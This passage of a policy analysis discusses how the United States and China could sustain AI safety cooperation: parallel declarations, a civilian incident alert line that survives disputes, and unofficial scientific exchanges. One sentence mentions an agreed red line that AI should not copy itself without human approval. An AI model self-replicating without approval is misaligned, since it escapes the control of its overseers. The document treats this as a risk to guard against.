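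Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This advice is sensible, but Washington ignored it when it issued its chip rule three days before the Shenzhen summit. It is also a mild form of linkage, because it makes conditions for safety talks depend on the timing of trade measures. Delaying a restriction by a week or two would be a small concession for Washington, but a rule against new restrictions near any meeting would be a much larger one if the two sides met every month.

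### Parallel declarations

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would have each country take precautions for its own reasons while the two exchange information. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now and that standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

This fits the finding that governments most easily keep promises they would have made anyway. It also requires no verification and no meetings that a government could cancel in anger. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was an example.

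But parallel promises on AI would be as easy to abandon as the American climate plan for 2035 was, and a government might abandon them without saying so. Such promises also can't solve a problem that neither country will tackle unless the other does. If slowing the most advanced AI ever becomes necessary, parallel action may not be enough, and Sheehan accepts that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.

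### An alert line that survives a dispute

The incident channel announced in September is the only proposal that the two governments have adopted in principle. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest rules to help it last. It would be voluntary, carry only technical facts about incidents and leave accusations of deliberate attack to other channels. Civilian agencies would run it, because Beijing often cuts military contacts first. The State Department, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could be paired with China's foreign ministry, with support from China's internet regulator. Staff would use the channel for routine exchanges as well as emergencies.

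Routine use may matter more than it seems, because regular messages would give both sides a reason to keep staff in place, and they would lose something every week during a halt instead of only when there was an accident. In the Taiwan example, that would raise Beijing's expected loss from a halt even if it thought a serious accident very unlikely.

Written messages would also suit the Chinese system better than telephone calls. Freeman and McFarland endorse Ruhl's idea of a text line that lets the receiver confirm a message has arrived without formally replying. A junior official could confirm receipt without waiting for the leadership.

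The two presidents could also promise never to suspend the line. Such a promise would give both governments more reason not to halt it, but it could also make a halt a more powerful gesture, because breaking a presidential promise signals more anger than cancelling an ordinary meeting. A routine technical arrangement with little publicity might be safer. The two governments held regular low-profile talks in the 1950s, when they did not recognise each other and Washington repeatedly made nuclear threats, and they kept the talks going until Kissinger's visit in 1971.

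Godek and Elmgren use the 1998 military maritime agreement as their precedent for a lasting dialogue, but Beijing cancelled a meeting under it over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. The agreement survived, which suggests that a formal basis helps talks to resume. An alert line needs to keep working during such disputes, because restoring it a year after an accident would be too late.

### Research without government sponsors

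Unofficial research exchanges have the best record of continuing through disputes. Examples include the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading AI scientists from both countries have met five times since October 2023. At the 2024 Beijing session, they agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including that it should not copy itself without human approval.

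These exchanges need no government budget, but they do need visas and some official tolerance. Xiao reports that researchers have fewer chances to meet and wants venues online or in third countries, where taking part would not put later travel at risk. Chinese institutions are closer to their government than most Western institutions are to theirs. Yaqi Li notes in China Focus that this helps their findings reach Chinese policymakers but makes foreign partners wonder whether they are hearing independent views.

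Exchanges between scientists can prepare definitions and tests for officials to use, though scientists cannot themselves order a company to fix its model or tell an army that an intrusion was an accident. Li suggests appointing people to pass the results of these exchanges to each country's standards bodies. Exchanges can also carry messages. In 2020 unofficial contacts told the Pentagon that China feared an attack, which helped to prompt Milley's reassuring call. That required organisations that both sides already knew. Freeman and McFarland used to work at one of them, the United States Institute of Peace, which depended on congressional funding and has since closed.
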